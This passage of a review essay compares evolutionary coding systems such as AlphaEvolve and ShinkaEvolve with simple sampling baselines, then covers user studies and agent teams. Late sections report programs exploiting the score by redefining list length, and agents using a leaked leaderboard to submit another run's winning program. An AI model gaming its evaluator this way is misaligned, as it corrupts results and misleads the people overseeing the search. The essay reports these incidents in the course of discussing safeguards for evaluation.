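One of the simple methods, independent sampling, uses the model to generate many programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model for another batch by showing it a random sample of those that ran without errors. High-scoring programs are no more likely to be chosen, so the method lacks the selection that defines evolutionary search.

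Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The table shows five of these problems. AlphaEvolve's published scores are for reference only, because its budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
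| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can generate and test more programs at the same time.

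The kissing number is the clear exception. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, beating the record of 592, while none of the $20 searches got beyond 438. A larger budget or the way people framed the problem could explain the gap. Google's experts had learned that AlphaEvolve did better on kissing numbers in search mode than when it wrote out the arrangement directly. Gideoni and colleagues gave their systems little expert knowledge, so their test can't separate the two possible causes.

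They also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and luck affects any single run. But the simple methods did well on other tasks too. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six.

Simple searches can remain competitive at larger budgets. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and others, including several of AlphaEvolve's developers, on finding formal proofs for open mathematical problems. In that work, a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve even at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets. None was reliably better than a simple baseline, and OpenEvolve's full method came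 last.

### Which edits raise the score

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the full history of 121 searches, because a final score doesn't show whether a search found a new idea or just better settings for an old one. They used four open-source systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA) with five language models on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Each search ran for 100 rounds.

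A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common was adjusting numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times as high. Adding an outside software library appeared to raise the odds by a factor of 3.6, but that figure is less reliable because the model's labels for this type didn't agree well with human labels.

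The searches also repeated themselves. In the typical search, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same chain of edits. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 searches. The chains leading to the best programs were short, with a median of six steps from the seed in mathematics and four in the programming contests. Most of the budget went on candidates that contributed nothing to the final program.

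Pelleriti and colleagues then tested whether the later rounds were necessary. They took programs from the middle of a search, kept their structure and tuned only their numerical settings with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose the next values to try. The comparison is:

tuning gap = final score of the evolutionary search − best score after tuning the earlier program

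In 13 of 15 cases, the later rounds of search scored no higher than an earlier program tuned with only 24 evaluations. In one geometry problem, the search had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its earlier programs produced a score of 0.886. On mathematical tasks, a user could therefore stop the evolutionary search early and switch to an ordinary optimizer.

They also went back to 36 edits that had set a new best score and gave a model the original prompt for each one ten times. The model almost never reproduced the same program, but its median score was 76% of the original, so any model that saw the same prompt could have achieved much of each breakthrough. But the prompts contained programs from earlier in the search, so this doesn't show that the model could have done as well from the start.

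These results may not carry over fully to AlphaEvolve, which typically tries thousands of candidates. A search of 100 rounds has little time to develop several different approaches. But the repetition grew worse as the searches went on, so running them longer wouldn't necessarily help.

### Making a model work like a scientist

More careful reasoning might help if blind variation wastes effort. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a system that required a language model to follow the scientific method. The model wrote a hypothesis and predicted the score before each change, then compared the prediction with the result. Its task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The resulting program was more accurate than STREME, a standard tool, and 11 times as fast.

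Smith then registered a plan to test which parts of the system mattered. The test used ten versions of the loop, each with some parts removed or changed. Smith ran each version ten times, scoring 15 programs per run, and compared the results with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model, GLM-4.7.

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts that used a simple prompt. The full scientific method averaged 0.794 after 15 programs, compared with an expected 0.846 for the best of 15 independent attempts, and it used seven to eight times as much text. The actual score fell inside the model's predicted range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the version. The best version, which scored 0.890, had the shortest prompt, with little more than the problem, the evaluator's interface and the last attempt.

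Building on the last attempt therefore did help on the score that the loop was trying to raise. The advantage disappeared on real DNA held out of the search. There the measure was the chance that a program ranks a sequence the protein binds above a random one, averaged over 53 proteins:

| Approach | Best held-out score |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.877 |
| Independent attempts | 0.876 |
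| Shortest prompt | 0.874 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.862 |
| CodeEvolve | 0.862 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.856 |

Smith chose these programs by their held-out scores, so all the figures are somewhat too high. One of several modified CodeEvolve runs reached 0.882, but no approach reached that score repeatedly. Programs from the end of the longest searches did much worse, at 0.58 to 0.60, or found no patterns at all in real DNA, because they had adapted to the artificial data used for scoring.

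Smith concludes that such systems succeed by sampling what a model already knows and selecting the best of it. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task and one fairly modest model. The study is more convincing as evidence that extra steps can use a lot of resources without improving the result, even when each step seems sensible.

### What people contribute

All of the equal-budget tests kept the problem and the evaluator fixed. For the uncertainty inequality in the table, AlphaEvolve and the other systems had all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that it was easier to optimize and covered a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482, a gain more than ten times as large as the gain from searching with the old formulation.

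Hints seem to matter too, though the evidence is thinner. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known circle packing in all three runs with its standard expert prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, a difference this large in favour of the hints would arise by chance one time in five.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how people arrive at a good set-up. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, spent nine months developing a new interface for AlphaEvolve with experts inside the company. They then studied 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. All were faculty members or senior researchers, and some rarely wrote code.

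Each participant had a 45-minute introduction and could then use AlphaEvolve for three months on problems they chose. They could also ask the development team for help in a shared channel. The researchers interviewed them after three to four weeks and analysed the interviews, the messages and the records of every experiment.

The 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each. They typically started with short trials, looked at the results, changed the problem or the score, and only later launched searches lasting several days. Several published papers on what they found.

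One exchange in the study shows the kind of work involved. A mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. Counting only the slices didn't show whether AlphaEvolve was getting closer to a solution with one fewer slice. The mathematician and the team discussed giving credit for cutting most of the edges. But cutting 99% of them can be a very different problem from cutting them all, so they considered a high penalty for every edge missed. This would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

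Participants also had to stop programs from exploiting the score. One program created its own type of list and changed what its length meant. Another AI model checked each new set-up for known weaknesses, but new weaknesses still appeared during searches.

Even expert users in the study needed many attempts to specify what they wanted. The study doesn't measure how much this work improved the results, because it had no comparison group that had to keep its first set-up. The participants also had help that most users don't get, and some of AlphaEvolve's developers co-wrote the study. The independent test with the uncertainty inequality is better evidence of the effect's size, although it covers only one problem in detail.

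### Weighing the three explanations

The success of simple sampling supports crediting the language model with the gains. With a strong enough model, even one-sentence requests can succeed, and GPT-6 Pro produced record Ramsey graphs this way. But a strong model alone isn't always enough. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Ultra failed to produce the gadgets that AlphaEvolve found for the hardness proofs, although both are newer than the models in the white paper. The model also doesn't need to be one of the strongest, since a small one beat AlphaEvolve's circle packings once the problem was well defined.

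Those gadgets are also the best evidence for the search, along with the component tests and the 15 edits behind the matrix multiplication method. Supporters of evolutionary search can fairly object that outsiders have mostly tested it with small budgets, on problems where a good program is only a few edits away. But sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs. The tests support making repeated attempts with feedback from a reliable evaluator, but give little support to the more elaborate methods of choosing which programs to build on.

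Problem design had the largest effect of anything that researchers changed under controlled conditions. A good formulation makes an improvement possible, but a person or a program still has to try out the details. People had worked on many of these problems for years without finding the improvements that a search produced within days. At PacBio, Google's team had thought of banded alignment and given up on it before AlphaEvolve made it work.

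For mathematical problems, most of the gain probably comes from a capable model working on a well-posed problem, and the exact search algorithm matters least. The evidence is weaker for tasks such as chip design and database software, where a single test can take hours and nobody has published a comparison with simple sampling. Careful selection could matter more there, because slow tests limit how many attempts a user can make.

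Models are also taking over some of the human work. In the user study, an AI assistant used a short description to write the starting program, the evaluator and the code for drawing the results. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they had needed to write the code themselves.

### Agents that direct their own search

In AlphaEvolve, a fixed algorithm decides which earlier programs the language model sees. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* points out that people still design the loop around the evolving code, even in systems that adapt their search strategy. A coding agent, which can run programs and use other tools, could make these decisions itself.

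Farahbakhsh and colleagues built AgentDiscover to test this. The agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs its own experiments and submits a program when it judges the program ready. It can use a method such as MAP-Elites, combine it with another or ignore it. When the agent stops making progress, it records what it has learned and a new session takes over. Starting fresh saves money, because the model doesn't have to reread a long history, and makes the agent less likely to stick with an old idea.

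On a programming task from Anthropic, AgentDiscover's program needed 960 processor cycles, the lowest count in the comparison. All the systems used Claude Opus 5 and had the same budget. On 11 other tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every system that used the same model. As with CodeEvolve, the winning system's developers ran the comparison, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

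Their main argument is that a stronger future model can write better programs within a fixed search algorithm but can't improve how the search proceeds, while an agent can improve both. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *AgenticEvolve*, where each island has its own agent that runs experiments between official evaluations.

Google now also offers general agent teams through Teamwork, a feature of its Antigravity software that lets several agents work together and criticize one another's results for hours or days. Google (2026) reported on 31 August that teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller models, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with a proof checked in Lean. The agents also wrote from scratch a processor simulator that could start an operating system.

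Tasks like these are a poor fit for AlphaEvolve, which works by improving a program that already runs. Teamwork's agents came much closer to AlphaEvolve's usual work when they improved ParlayHash, an existing software library for storing and finding data, so that it could add entries twice as fast and use 25% less memory. Vahab Mirrokni's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*, published by Google Research on 13 November, describes further work in mathematics, chemistry and software, all of it in collaboration with human experts. Agent teams therefore still need people to choose problems and judge results.

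A dedicated system still has practical advantages. It can test many candidates at once, and the user can set the number in advance. It also gives the language model fewer opportunities to interfere with the test. In Smith's study, a temporary data leak let agents read the leaderboard, and agents in two runs submitted copies of another run's winning program. Smith excluded the affected data. AgentDiscover guards against interference by running its evaluator on a separate server, and AlphaEvolve's cloud service divides the work the same way. A company that has built such an evaluator for AlphaEvolve could reuse much of it with an agent team.

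There appears to be no published comparison of AlphaEvolve and Teamwork on the same tasks at the same cost. Both are now available outside Google, so customers could run the comparison themselves. They would need to give both systems the same model, hints and evaluator, and include simple repeated sampling as a baseline.
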